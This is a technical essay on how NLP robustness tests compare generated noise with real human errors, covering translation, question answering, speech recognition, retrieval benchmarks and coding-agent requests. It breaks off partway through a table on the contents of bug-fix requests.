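The post is the same in every row, but its measured noise ranges from one word in seven to two in three. Under the second reading, "well" is correct and the rate in the second row falls to 29 per cent. Noise rates for found text therefore depend partly on the normaliser's rules, so comparing them with a typo program's rate can mislead.

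### Real posts and their clean versions

FAUST, a collection of Czech sentences that users typed into an online translator, comes closest to ordinary use. Náplava and colleagues tested the standard system on it, along with two systems built to cope with noise.

| System | BLEU, as typed | BLEU, corrected by people | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.3 | 50.9 | 7.6 |
| Standard, with an automatic corrector first | 44.1 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
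| Trained partly on KaziText noise | 47.0 | 50.5 | 3.5 |

Of the 7.6 points the standard system lost, the automatic corrector recovered 0.8 and training on generated noise recovered 3.7, about half. Noise training also lowered the score on corrected text by 0.4 points. Without the clean half of each pair, a reader could not tell that about half of the loss remained after noise training. The BLEU scores ignore capitalization, so translations were not penalized for copying a user's careless capitals. The paper does not describe the rules for correcting slang or unclear sentences, so it is unknown how much interpretation went into the 50.9.

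#### French posts in which everyone is Jean

Rosales Núñez and colleagues sampled their 400 sentences from an existing corpus of French social media posts with English translations. One team member marked each departure from standard French, sorted it into 13 types and wrote a standard form for it. The clean versions also leave out hashtags, emojis and written laughter such as "mdrrr", and they replace every name with "Jean". In a post mocking a player who can't score more than 1 at the phone game Flappy Bird, both the player and the game become "Jean". In another post, which admires three footballers by name, all three become "Jean".

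Replacing names removes a real difficulty, because names are often unfamiliar strings. But names also occur in edited text, so counting them as noise extends the term beyond departures from what the writer meant. The team rewrote the English references to match, so the clean and noisy translations seem to have had different correct answers, although a pair should share the same one. A system that copies "Jean" three times will easily match the new reference, so some of the 5-point loss may come from simpler sentences.

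Because the marking pairs each departure with its own standard form, a program can restore any of them one at a time and build versions of a post with exactly one, two or three departures. The table gives a Transformer system's score on the noisy versions as a share of its score on the normalised ones.

| Departures in the sentence | Sentences | Share of the clean BLEU score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,306 | 96% |
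| 2 | 1,776 | 89% |
| 3 | 1,439 | 86% |
| 4 or more | 1,089 | 84% |

Rosales Núñez and colleagues describe the decline as linear and infer that the departures act independently. A curve that flattens fits the figures at least as well, since the decline is 7 per cent for the second departure, 3 for the third and 2 for the rest. The same posts appear in several rows, in different combinations, so the 5,610 sentences provide much less independent evidence than 5,610 distinct sentences would.

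When each type of departure was tested alone, emojis hurt the Transformer most, reducing its score to 75 per cent of its clean score. The figure was 103 per cent for phonetic spelling and 102 per cent for missing accents, so the system did slightly better on those noisy versions. The researchers take these two results as a sign that normalising adds a little artificial noise. The check is useful because comparing an original with a harder clean version can't show how much the original's errors hurt the system.

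#### RoCS-MT: standard but natural English

Bawden and Sagot wanted harder posts than those in MTNT. They searched Reddit for forms such as "ppl", "gr8" and "alot", ran a rough classifier over the results and picked interesting passages by hand. This gave them 1,922 English sentences from 391 posts. Bawden, a native speaker, normalised them all, consulting people who knew topics such as video gaming where necessary. She aimed to normalise as much as possible while keeping the sentences as something a person might naturally write. She therefore kept "lol", because hardly anyone writes it out in full, but changed "btw" to "by the way". She also removed capitals and stretched letters used for emphasis.

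Some decisions depended on understanding the scene, not just the literal words. For example, "HOW DARE YOU SWEAR IN FRONT OF MY SUN" became a question about "my son".

Professional translators could see the original posts but worked from the normalised English and wrote standard language in five target languages. Bawden and Sagot chose this to avoid arbitrary decisions, such as which letter to misspell in a German word when the English word was misspelled. As a result, a system that carries the writer's style into its translation can score lower. GPT-4 translated "moooorrreeee" as "viiiieeeel", a stretched form of the German for "much", while the reference had no stretched word.

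The table shows COMET scores, multiplied by 100, for four of the systems that translated the sentences into German in 2023. Two of the four are anonymous online services, labelled W and M.

| System | Normalised | As posted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 89.2 | 80.9 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4 | 86.9 | 83.7 | 3.2 |
| NLLB | 83.7 | 78.3 | 5.4 |
| M | 84.7 | 71.4 | 13.3 |

W did better on the normalised text, but GPT-4 did better on the posts as written and had the smallest drop between the two versions in every language pair. These systems are old, and Bawden and Sagot warn that GPT-4 may have seen the Reddit posts in training. That would help it particularly on the noisy side, because the normalised versions were new.

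These losses exclude errors from automatic sentence splitting. Bawden and Sagot split the posts into sentences by hand, including where the writer had run two together without a full stop, and used the same split for both versions. Splitting software found 1,660 sentences in the raw posts and 1,996 in the normalised ones. A real translation service has to rely on such software, so the paired scores probably understate its losses.

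Describing the noise in RoCS-MT as "spelling" can be misleading. Punctuation changes affect 1,259 of its 1,922 sentences and capitalisation changes 1,059, while spelling errors affect 261. Phonetic spellings account for another 268 sentence-level annotations. Nishimwe and colleagues compare RoCS-MT with MultiLexNorm, a collection of tweets whose normalisers corrected words such as "cnt" but left "ain't" alone and kept everything in lower case. They found that the vocabulary of the original tweets was 1 per cent more varied than that of the clean versions, compared with 13 per cent for the Reddit sentences in RoCS-MT. The Reddit posts may be noisier, or Bawden may have changed more when normalising them, and the measure can't separate the two.

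#### PheMT: one expression at a time

Fujii, Mita and colleagues (2020) built *PheMT* from MTNT's Japanese comments. They discarded pairs with poor translations and had crowd workers find four kinds of expressions, including abbreviated nouns, colloquial spellings and words in an unusual script. For three of these kinds, the workers then wrote the standard form. In one comment, "kanachii", a childlike spelling of the word for "sad", became "kanashii". The rest of the sentence stayed the same, including any slang or emoji, so the edited expression is the only thing in the text that could change the translation.

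Fujii and colleagues gave each task to five workers and kept a result only if a majority gave the same answer. This limits the influence of any one worker, but it also removes expressions that people read differently. The remaining items are therefore more likely to be valid and less like the hardest real comments. The researchers also dropped sentences with more than one expression of the same kind.

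They measured the BLEU score of the whole sentence and the share of targeted expressions that the system translated correctly. The table gives the results for a system they trained on 14 million sentence pairs.

| Expression | Sentences | BLEU, original → normalised | Expressions correct, original → normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviated noun | 348 | 14.5 → 14.4 | 33.6% → 33.0% |
| Colloquial spelling | 172 | 13.8 → 14.9 | 14.5% → 24.4% |
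| Unusual script | 103 | 13.7 → 15.3 | 13.6% → 38.8% |

With unusual scripts, BLEU rose by only 1.6 points, while the number of correct expressions rose from 14 of the 103 to 40. A single word has little effect on a score for the whole sentence, even when the reader needs that word. Writing out abbreviations made no difference to this system, but a smaller one trained on 3.9 million pairs gained 6.4 percentage points from it. The larger system had probably seen more of the abbreviations in training.

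### Pairs from Wikipedia's edit history

Normalising noisy text requires someone to write the clean version. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, avoided this by using two versions of a passage that Wikipedia editors had already written. Many reading benchmarks, including SQuAD, take their passages from Wikipedia, and editors have revised those articles many times.

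1. They collected every revision of the articles behind a benchmark and compared each with the next.
2. They kept paragraphs that an editor had modified, provided both versions were longer than 500 characters. The older version became the original and the newer one the perturbed passage.
3. They looked for originals that matched a passage in the benchmark. If a passage had several edits, they picked one at random.
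4. They kept questions whose accepted answers all still appeared in the newer passage.

The edits left the questions and correct answers unchanged and did very little harm on SQuAD. Sixteen models from the BERT family lost between 0.2 and 1.5 per cent of their F1 score, and the largest loss on answerable questions alone was 3.06 per cent. Flan-T5 and the larger language models mostly lost less than 1.4 per cent, and two scores rose slightly. The exception was Falcon-7B, which lost 5.4 per cent on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions without an answer.

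#### Which edits caused failures

Wu and colleagues collected 384 cases from SQuAD 2.0 in which at least one of the BERT-type models answered correctly from the original passage but wrongly from the edited one. They compared these with 384 cases in which every model answered correctly from both versions. After removing duplicate passages, annotators sorted a sample of the edits by purpose, such as rephrasing, adding information or vandalism. The mix of purposes was similar for failures and successes, and the size of the edit hardly mattered. Edits that improved a passage could cause failures, and vandalism sometimes helped a model find the answer.

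The position of the edit mattered much more. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5 per cent of the successes on answerable questions but only 34.5 per cent of the failures.

Two annotators then answered the questions behind 210 of the failures using only the edited passages, a stricter check than showing them both versions, and a third settled disagreements. They found the correct answer in 86 per cent of cases, so about 30 failures may have come from flaws in the test. The unedited passages were not checked this way, and people would also have missed some answers there, so the edits may have spoiled fewer than 30 questions. The check covers only SQuAD 2.0.

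#### Choosing past failures makes losses look larger

The much larger losses in the same paper come from two challenge sets, for which Wu and colleagues kept only questions where at least one BERT-type model had succeeded with one version of the passage and failed with the other. For each pair of neighbouring revisions, a search procedure counted the failures in both directions and labelled the version with fewer failures as the original, provided that version was in the benchmark. The "perturbed" passage could therefore be the older one.

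The sets contain 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and 442 from SQuAD 2.0. The 22 large language models tested on them lost an average of 10.7 per cent on the first set and 9.4 per cent on the second. The table compares four models' losses on all the edited SQuAD 1.1 passages with their losses on the selected ones.

| Model | Change on all edited passages | Change on the selected passages |
|---|---|---|
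| Gemma 2 9B | −0.9% | −8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.4% | −15.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −1.0% | −12.1% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.4% | −13.2% |

The example of 1,000 invented questions above shows how selection does this. If a developer keeps only the 60 questions that the first system got right without noise and wrong with it, that system scores 100 per cent on the clean versions and zero on the noisy ones. If a second system also had 60 such failures in the full test, 20 of them on the same questions, it would lose about 33 points on the selected set, although its drop on all 1,000 questions might be the same 4 points. The questions that noise made easier are left out of the selected set, so nothing offsets the losses.

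Such sets are useful as stress tests. Wu and colleagues did not use any of the large language models to choose the questions, so those models' losses are good evidence that different kinds of model have trouble with the same passages. GPT-4o, for instance, fell from 93.2 to 85.9 per cent on the first set. But the size of these losses doesn't show how much an ordinary edit would lower scores. The figures of about 1 per cent are the relevant ones for that.

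Selection also complicates the retraining results. Wu and colleagues retrained six BERT-type models with edited passages added to the training data and tested them on the challenge sets. On the first set, the relative drop in F1 from original to edited passages shrank from 15.2 to 11.2 per cent for DeBERTa and from 32.4 to 18.2 per cent for DistilBERT, the weakest model. More than half of DistilBERT's apparent gain came from doing worse on the original passages, where its F1 fell from 70.5 to 63.4. Its F1 on the edited passages rose from 47.6 to 51.9. RoBERTa did slightly worse on both kinds of passage after retraining.

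Adding generated noise to the training data, such as scanning errors, swapped letters or deleted words, also helped, sometimes more than adding the real edits. In translation, by contrast, Belinkov and Bisk found that training on rule-made errors did little to help models handle human ones. However, the test was built from the failures of a group of models that included the retrained ones. Some of those failures must have been bad luck, so a model retrained in any way would probably get a few of the questions right. Retraining on the original data with a different random seed would show how much of the improvement is due to chance.

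#### Did the correct answer survive on DROP?

The thirteen language models had their largest average loss, 22.2 per cent, on DROP, a benchmark whose questions require counting, comparing or calculating from a passage. They lost an average of 3.9 per cent on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ and 4.7 per cent on HotpotQA, which combines facts from several paragraphs. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural edits significantly impair the kind of reasoning DROP requires.

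A simpler possible explanation is that their filter looks for the old answer in the new passage. This works fairly well when the answer is a phrase copied from the passage, but in DROP the reader often has to calculate the answer. Suppose a passage about a battle on 15 May reports 40 dead and 25 wounded, and the question asks how many more died than were wounded. The answer is 15. If a later editor corrects the number of dead to 42, the right answer becomes 17, but the question still passes the filter because "15" appears in the date. A model that correctly answers 17 is then marked wrong.

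Nobody checked how often this happened, because the human validation did not include DROP. Individual models' losses range from 7.8 to 43.2 per cent, and several are close to simple fractions such as two-ninths and two-elevenths, so few questions may have passed the filter. The team also had to use a language model to guess which Wikipedia article each DROP passage came from. The 22 per cent figure is weak evidence about reasoning until people have answered the edited questions.

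A milder version of the problem occurs in SQuAD 2.0. One question asks what Jacksonville suffered from after World War I. The original passage gives no answer because it discusses the years after World War II. A vandal changed the number of the war in the passage, and two models then answered "rapid urban sprawl". The test counts this as an error, although the edited passage no longer clearly rules that answer out.

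#### Is a later edit noise?

Most of these edits are not noise, because adding a sentence or updating a figure produces standard text with new information. In one example, an editor added names to a list of a university's alumni, including a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs. When asked which Goldman Sachs chief executive had studied there, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B answered correctly from the original passage but named the new person after the edit. Both passages are well written, and the models failed because the edited one contains a plausible wrong answer.

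Wu and colleagues call the edits natural because the people who made them were not trying to test a model. The edits still become perturbations once a researcher puts them into a benchmark, where they measure whether a system can handle a different passage on the same subject. That is useful to a developer whose system reads web pages that change over time, but not to one who wants to know how a system handles typos.

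Wikipedia's edit histories can supply real noise paired with clean text. When an editor only corrects a misspelling, the older paragraph is the noisy version and the newer one is the clean version. Belinkov and Bisk's French and German error lists came from corrections of this kind, but they left out the sentences in which the misspelled words appeared. Keeping the whole sentence would preserve the error where the writer made it and pair it with a correction made for reasons unrelated to the test. Such pairs would cover only the errors that Wikipedia's editors noticed, in encyclopaedia prose, which most users never write.

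## Whether generated noise can stand in for human noise

Real errors paired with clean text are scarce and slow to collect, so many teams test with synthetic voices and programs that generate typos instead. A test on generated noise can agree with a test on human noise in four ways.

- It reveals the same weaknesses.
- It gives the same size of robustness drop.
- It puts several systems in the same order.
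- It favours the same remedy, such as a spelling corrector or training on noisy text.

Agreement of one kind does not guarantee the others, as these three invented systems show.

| System | Clean score | Score on generated noise | Score on human noise | Drop, generated | Drop, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 78 | 87 | 12 | 3 |
| B | 85 | 70 | 81 | 15 | 4 |
| C | 80 | 60 | 74 | 20 | 6 |

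The generated test shows that every system has a weakness and ranks the three correctly, but its drops are three to four times as large as those from human noise. If retraining system A on noisy text cuts its drop from noise by two-thirds but lowers its clean-text score by two points, its score on generated noise rises from 78 to 84, while its score on human noise stays at 87. The retraining therefore looks worthwhile only on the generated test.

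### The order of systems

Ravichander and colleagues advise researchers to collect human noise whenever they can. Where that is difficult, they argue, generated test sets can guide the choice of model, because their four question-answering systems ranked in the same order under every type of noise. RoBERTa came first on all six main test sets, followed by BERT, BiDAF-ELMo and BiDAF.

Most of that agreement was easy to achieve. The two stronger systems led the two weaker ones by at least nine points on clean questions, so noise would have had to affect the systems very unevenly for a weaker one to overtake a stronger one. BERT and RoBERTa are a better test because BERT led by only 0.2 points on clean questions. RoBERTa led on all three generated sets, by 1.9 to 4.4 points, and on all three human ones, by 1.5 to 6.5. A developer could therefore have used any of the generated sets to pick the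 system that did better on human noise, which the clean scores would not have shown. This is a success for generated noise, but the evidence comes from a single pair of systems.

The order was less stable elsewhere in the same experiments. All eight synthetic voices put BiDAF-ELMo ahead of BiDAF, while three of the four people who read the same 100 questions aloud put BiDAF ahead, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. Gaps that small on 100 questions could be chance. Ranking the systems by their drops also gave mixed results, as BERT lost less than BiDAF-ELMo to the program's typos but more to the retyped questions. RoBERTa had the smallest drop on all six sets, so the generated tests identified the most robust system.

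Four systems are too few to test a ranking properly. Researchers often compare two rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of systems:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Four systems make only six pairs, so one swap lowers tau from 1 to 0.67.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) ranked 23 recent language models on three benchmarks before and after a program changed the wording or sentence structure. The altered text was in standard English and there was no human-made version, so the experiment cannot directly test whether generated noise can replace human noise. It does show how well a ranking holds up when the input changes. Tau between the original and altered rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.99. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge,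 synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average but left tau at 0.98, so only two or three of the 253 pairs of models changed order.

Clean scores predict most of the order of models on altered text, so a generated test that ranks systems correctly may only repeat what the clean test showed. For a developer deciding whether to trust generated noise, this stability matters more than the instability that Kostić and colleagues stress, though some models did move a long way. GPT-OSS-120b, for example, rose from 14th to 9th on SQuAD after changes of sentence structure. A generated test adds information when it separates systems with similar clean scores, and those pairs are also the most likely to swap places. On MMLU, GPT-OSS-20b led GPT-4.1-mini by 0.7 points before words were replaced with synonyms and trailed by 0.6 afterwards.

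Rankings are also unstable in the middle when generated noise is compared directly with human rewriting. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems, each combining one of two language models with one of two ways of deciding whether to search a document collection before answering. A program added spelling errors to the questions, and 12 annotators rewrote some of the questions in their own words. On questions that need several facts, the systems scored as follows.

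| System | Original questions | Generated spelling errors | Human rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, model writes its own searches | 59.2 | 45.8 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, searches when its confidence is low | 37.6 | 23.0 | 17.9 |
| QwQ-32B, searches when its confidence is low | 26.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, model writes its own searches | 20.2 | 9.8 | 12.1 |

The best and worst systems kept their ranks on the human rewrites, but the middle two swapped. The swap is weak evidence because annotators rewrote only 100 questions from this dataset, twice each. Their rewrites were also mostly paraphrases, shorter than the originals, so the two sets differ in the kind of change as well as in who made it. Jang and colleagues call the difference between human and generated rewrites a realism gap in current tests.

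### Synthetic voices and real ones

Researchers in speech recognition have compared more systems directly, because a synthesiser can read out the transcript of any recording. *2M-BELEBELE* (2024) tested three recognisers on human and synthetic readings of the same texts in 22 languages. In ten languages, one pair of recognisers swapped rank, which amounts to 10 of the 66 pairs. In six of those ten, the two recognisers were within 1.5 percentage points of each other on human speech. The researchers concluded that synthetic speech may be unreliable for benchmarks even in widely studied languages such as French and Spanish. Their figures support that conclusion mainly for recognisers of similar quality.

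Synthetic speech was usually the harder test in that experiment but the easier one in the spoken questions of Ravichander and colleagues. The two studies used different synthesisers and recognisers, so nobody can assume in advance whether synthetic speech will be harder or easier than human speech.

*Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026) measured several kinds of agreement between human and synthetic speech. The researchers took 507 Turkish sentences recorded by volunteers, made synthetic copies with three programs, and ran up to 19 recognisers on both. Some copies used a program's stock voice. Others used a clone of the volunteer's voice, and some also imitated the background noise and sound quality of the original recording. The table shows four of the combinations tested with all 19 recognisers.

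| Synthetic speech | Order of recognisers (tau) | Which sentences are hard (correlation) | Gap in word error rate | Worth in real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS, stock voice | 0.80 | 0.40 | 5.3 points | 10 |
| XTTS, cloned voice | 0.91 | 0.48 | 2.5 points | 60 |
| Chatterbox, cloned voice and recording conditions | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.9 points | 70 |
| VoxCPM2, cloned voice | 0.85 | 0.65 | 9.3 points | 4 |

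The last column gives the number of randomly chosen real recordings that would estimate the true error rates as well as the synthetic speech does. VoxCPM2 best reproduced which sentences recognisers find hard, but its speech was so easy to understand that its 507 sentences estimated error rates only as well as four real recordings. The XTTS clone reproduced sentence difficulty less well but estimated error rates as well as 60 real recordings.

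With a panel of six recognisers, the Chatterbox copies gave a perfect ranking in every condition, but with all 19, tau fell to between 0.90 and 0.95. A perfect ranking of a few systems is therefore weak evidence that a substitute will rank many systems as accurately.

A synthetic test can also miss a weakness almost entirely. *Back to Basics* (2026) compared recordings of children with synthetic child speech made from the same transcripts. Whisper Large V3, a widely used speech recogniser, had an error rate of 3.7 per cent on the synthetic speech and 21.7 per cent on the recordings.

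### The choice of remedy

Developers who have already chosen a system have the most reason to care whether a generated test leads to the right fix. Sidiropoulos, Vakulenko and Kanoulas (2022) tested this for spoken questions in *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval*, using a system that searches Wikipedia for passages that contain the answer. Google's synthesiser read 700 questions in an American accent, and four people with French, Greek, Indian and Russian accents divided the same questions between them. The same speech recogniser transcribed both versions. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the answer appeared in the top five passages.

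| Training questions | Synthetic voice | Human voices |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 38.9 | 16.6 |
| Clean and with generated typos | 46.9 | 24.8 |
| Clean and with synthetic speech errors | 55.4 | 30.0 |

The remedies ranked in the same order on both tests. Training on typos raised scores by about eight points on each, and training on speech errors raised them by 16.5 points on the synthetic voice and 13.3 on the human ones. Sidiropoulos and colleagues conclude that training on generated errors does not generalise well to human speech, because scores on human voices remained low. But the improvement carried over fairly well, and a developer using the synthetic test would have chosen the better remedy.

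The synthetic voice would have badly misled the same developer about the size of the problem. The system trained only on clean text found the answer to 66.3 per cent of the full set of clean questions. Its score fell by 27 points with the synthetic voice and by 50 with the human ones. The recogniser got 20.7 per cent of words wrong with the synthetic voice and 39.6 per cent with the human voices, so the system lost about 1.3 points per point of word error rate in both cases. The amount of noise explains most of the difference here too, although the clean score and the synthetic error rate come from the full test set and not the 700 questions.

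The comparison also confounds accent with whether the voice is human or synthetic. On the full test set, the system trained on American synthetic speech scored 54.8 with an American synthetic voice and 46.4 with an Indian one. Part of the shortfall on human voices may therefore come from the speakers' accents, and a synthetic test with more accents might have come closer to the human results.

#### Real misspelled searches

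In 2022, Shengyao Zhuang and Guido Zuccon introduced DL-Typo, a set of 60 real typed queries with misspellings, each paired with a hand-corrected version. In *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023) tested five training methods on these queries and on 6,980 search queries from MS MARCO. A program generated ten misspelled versions of each MS MARCO query.

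The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks. A query scores 1 if the highest-ranked relevant passage is first in the results, 0.5 if it is second, 0.33 if third, and so on. The MS MARCO version counts only the top ten results.

| Training method for a BERT-based search system | MS MARCO, clean → generated typos | DL-Typo, corrected → real typos |
|---|---|---|
| Clean queries only | 0.331 → 0.143 | 0.873 → 0.431 |
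| Adding misspelled queries | 0.334 → 0.227 | 0.806 → 0.530 |
| Also pulling each misspelled query towards its clean version | 0.335 → 0.234 | 0.864 → 0.536 |
| Also matching the passage scores of the clean query (self-teaching) | 0.333 → 0.237 | 0.852 → 0.525 |
| Self-teaching in both directions, from queries to passages and back | 0.336 → 0.260 | 0.833 → 0.558 |

The same methods rank first and last on both sets. The three in between rank in a different order, but 60 queries are too few to separate them. If the right passage for one query slips from first place to second, the average changes by 0.5/60, or 0.008, which is more than the gap between neighbouring methods. A year later, *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024) used the same 60 queries to test on real misspellings.

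The system trained only on clean queries lost 57 per cent of its score to generated typos and a similar 51 per cent to real ones. After training with the best method, it lost 23 per cent to generated typos but 33 per cent to real ones. The training and test typos came from the same generator, so the system may have done better on the generated test because it had learned that generator's patterns. The evidence is mixed, because the best method lost 13 per cent on both sets when Tasawong and colleagues used it with a model that reads individual characters.

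How much a noise generator lowers performance also depends on the text. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) found that paraphrasing lowered the performance of recent search models by 13 to 20 per cent on MS MARCO but by only about 3 per cent on HotpotQA, probably because queries average 6.0 words in MS MARCO and 17.6 in HotpotQA. The drop measured on long questions is therefore a poor estimate of the drop on short searches.

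#### A remedy that helps on one test and harms on the other

The clearest disagreement about remedies comes from the typed questions of Ravichander and colleagues, who tried several fixes on BERT and measured its F1 on both the program's typos and the retyped questions. One fix tries to replace nouns and adjectives in the question that do not occur in the passage with the most similar word that does. The others add one or more kinds of generated noise to the training questions. Before any fix, BERT's score on the program's typos is slightly higher than in their main results.

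| Remedy | Program's typos | Retyped questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 | 81.8 |
| Replacing unfamiliar nouns and adjectives | 74.3 | 82.6 |
| Training on typos | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| Training on speech errors | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Training on typos, speech errors and translation errors | 77.6 | 78.6 |

Training on all three kinds of error raised the score on the program's typos by 3.2 points, the second-largest gain of any remedy, but lowered the score on the retyped questions by 3.3. It also lowered BERT's score on clean questions by 4.0 points, and nearly half of the retyped questions were identical to the clean ones. The retyped questions had so few errors that the loss on clean text outweighed the gain from handling errors, as with the invented system A. The other remedies in the table changed the retyped score by less than a point, too little to say which is best.

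### What image recognition adds

Image recognition researchers have studied the same question with far more systems. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models that label photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They tested the models on artificial corruptions, such as blur, static and simulated fog, and on natural changes, such as new photographs that some of the same researchers had collected earlier by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

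They found that better models scored higher on almost everything, so raw scores could not show whether a model was robust or simply good. They therefore drew a trend line through 78 ordinary models, which predicts the score on the changed photographs from the score on the standard ones. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below that line:

effective robustness = score on the changed test − score predicted from clean accuracy

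Suppose ordinary models with 76 per cent accuracy on the standard photographs typically score 64 per cent on the new ones. A model that scores 76 and 67 has an effective robustness of three points. A model that scores 80 and 67 would have none if ordinary models with 80 per cent accuracy also typically score 67 on the new photographs.

On ImageNetV2, which repeated ImageNet's original data collection, clean accuracy predicted the scores of ordinary models almost perfectly, so any reasonable artificial test would have ranked them accurately. Once Taori and colleagues removed the effect of clean accuracy, the correlation between effective robustness to artificial corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. For images altered deliberately to fool a model, it was −0.05. Some corruptions, including blur and changes of brightness, predicted natural changes better than others,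 but training on them did not make models substantially more robust to those changes.

The choice of corruptions makes some difference. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, so that training against one corruption tended to protect against others in its group. They then built thousands of small benchmarks from these corruptions and measured how well each predicted the accuracy drops of 21 models on natural photographs. For ObjectNet, a set that shows everyday objects from unusual angles, benchmarks of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.70 when the corruptions came from two groups and 0.76 when they came from all six. These correlations may be much higher than 0.24 partly because they compare plain accuracy drops, without subtracting what clean accuracy predicts.

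The warning about clean accuracy also applies to text. Rankings of systems with very different clean scores, such as BiDAF and RoBERTa, are weak evidence of whether generated noise predicts human noise. Among the four question-answering systems, the useful comparison is between RoBERTa and BERT, because their clean scores were almost identical. RoBERTa did better on both kinds of noise.

The near-zero correlations may not carry over from images to text. The natural changes in the image study involved different photographs, with new objects, backgrounds and viewpoints, which blur and static do not imitate, whereas a typo program imitates a particular thing that people do. Laugros and colleagues cite a closer parallel, earlier evidence that robustness to artificial blur predicts robustness to real blur. If so, generated typos should predict the effect of real typos much better than the effect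 of informal writing in general. The translation experiments fit this prediction, since training with random edits recovered part of the loss to human misspellings but made almost no difference on Reddit comments.

### Tests that need not predict anything

Some researchers defend generated noise without claiming that it resembles human noise. A stress test only has to show that a failure can happen. If a system solves a problem and then fails it after a harmless change of one letter, its success depended on something it shouldn't have, even if few users would ever make that change. Generated tests can also isolate causes. Krone and colleagues, for example, traced BERT's failures on requests in capitals to a tokenizer that broke common words into single letters.

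Generated tests can also find failures that a sample of real inputs would probably miss, because a program can produce rare errors on demand. Suppose one message in 100,000 contains an error that makes a system give a dangerous answer. A test of 1,000 real messages would miss the error 99 times out of 100, but a service that handles ten million messages a day would receive about 100 such messages daily.

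The case for generated noise is strongest when people are deliberately looking for a model's weaknesses. People who respell insults to get past a moderation filter will keep trying spellings until one works, so how common a spelling is today doesn't show how common it will be tomorrow. Taori and colleagues make a similar point about images altered to fool a model, which are a security problem whether or not they predict natural failures. They did not want the weak correlations they found to discourage research on artificial corruptions.

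The main objection to generated noise is that time spent on failures users never meet is taken from failures they do meet. Which failures they meet depends partly on the rest of the product. *Enhancing Relevance of Embedding-based Retrieval at Walmart* (2024) reports that about 13 per cent of customers' queries contain errors, but the site already runs a spelling checker. A stress test that fed raw typos straight to the search model would mostly measure a problem the checker is there to solve. Because some misspellings get through, the researchers still trained the model on generated errors, and they adapted the generator to their customers. It inserts spaces inside words, since people type "air tag" for "airtag", and leaves numbers alone so that "iPhone 14" doesn't turn into a different product.

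Some stress-test failures are caused by the test itself. Tuncer and colleagues tested six speech recognisers with the stock XTTS voice and found that 24 per cent of the recogniser and sentence combinations produced an error only on the synthetic version. An engineer investigating those errors would often be studying the synthesiser rather than the recogniser.

Generated noise is useful for finding possible failures and their causes, but the size of the performance drop it causes isn't a sound basis for deciding which failures to fix first. A small set of real inputs is often enough for that decision. The 60 queries in DL-Typo were too few to rank three similar training methods, but they were enough to show that real misspellings halved the score of a search system trained only on clean text.

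## What noise tests show about reliability in real use

A test on real misspellings shows how badly a system handles a misspelled request. To know how often the system fails its users, a developer also needs to know how often they misspell. Reliability in use is a system's average performance over the requests people actually send, with each kind of request counted as often as it occurs:

reliability in use = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

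Each *w* is the share of requests of one kind, and each *s* is the system's score on that kind. The shares add up to 1. The table applies the formula to an invented assistant that scores 80 on clean, complete requests.

| Kind of request | Share of requests | Score | Drop | Share × drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and complete | 55% | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves out a useful detail | 35% | 74 | 6 | 2.10 |
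| Contains one typo | 9% | 78 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Has a typo in every other word | 1% | 50 | 30 | 0.30 |

The assistant's reliability in use is 77.4. In a stress test, heavy typos would cause a drop of 30 points, five times as much as missing details. But heavy typos lower reliability in use by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.1 for missing details. Reducing the loss from missing details by a sixth would therefore help users more than eliminating the loss from heavy typos.

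The formula treats all failures as equally bad. If people typed as carelessly as in the last row mainly during emergencies, and a wrong answer then did ten times the usual harm, that row would count for 3.0 points and become the largest. The sum also describes the whole population, so it doesn't show that the assistant scores only 50 for a user whose messages always look like the last row.

Researchers can use a generator such as MulTypo to measure the drop in accuracy at any typo rate, but they need a sample of real requests to learn how common each rate is. The sample also has to cover more than typed requests. Hu and colleagues found that spoken-style input reduced accuracy more than typos did on arithmetic and coding, so the share of users who dictate matters too.

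### Requests that leave things out

Coding agents are language models that read and change a program's files on request. Researchers usually compare them on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks made from problem reports that programmers posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Automated tests check whether the agent's changes solve each problem. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,229 of these reports with 718 real requests that developers had typed to coding agents. The requests came from a public log of coding sessions, which *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes.

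The table shows what requests to fix a bug contained, according to labels from GPT-5.4. In 88 per cent of the real requests, the developer only stated the problem or added minor context such as a link. Only 7 per cent of the benchmark reports contained so little information.

| Information in a bug-fix request | Real requests | Benchmark reports |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 99.8% | 100% |
| What should happen instead | 5.4% | 73.5% |
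| Steps that reproduce the fault | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Software versions and other details of the environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
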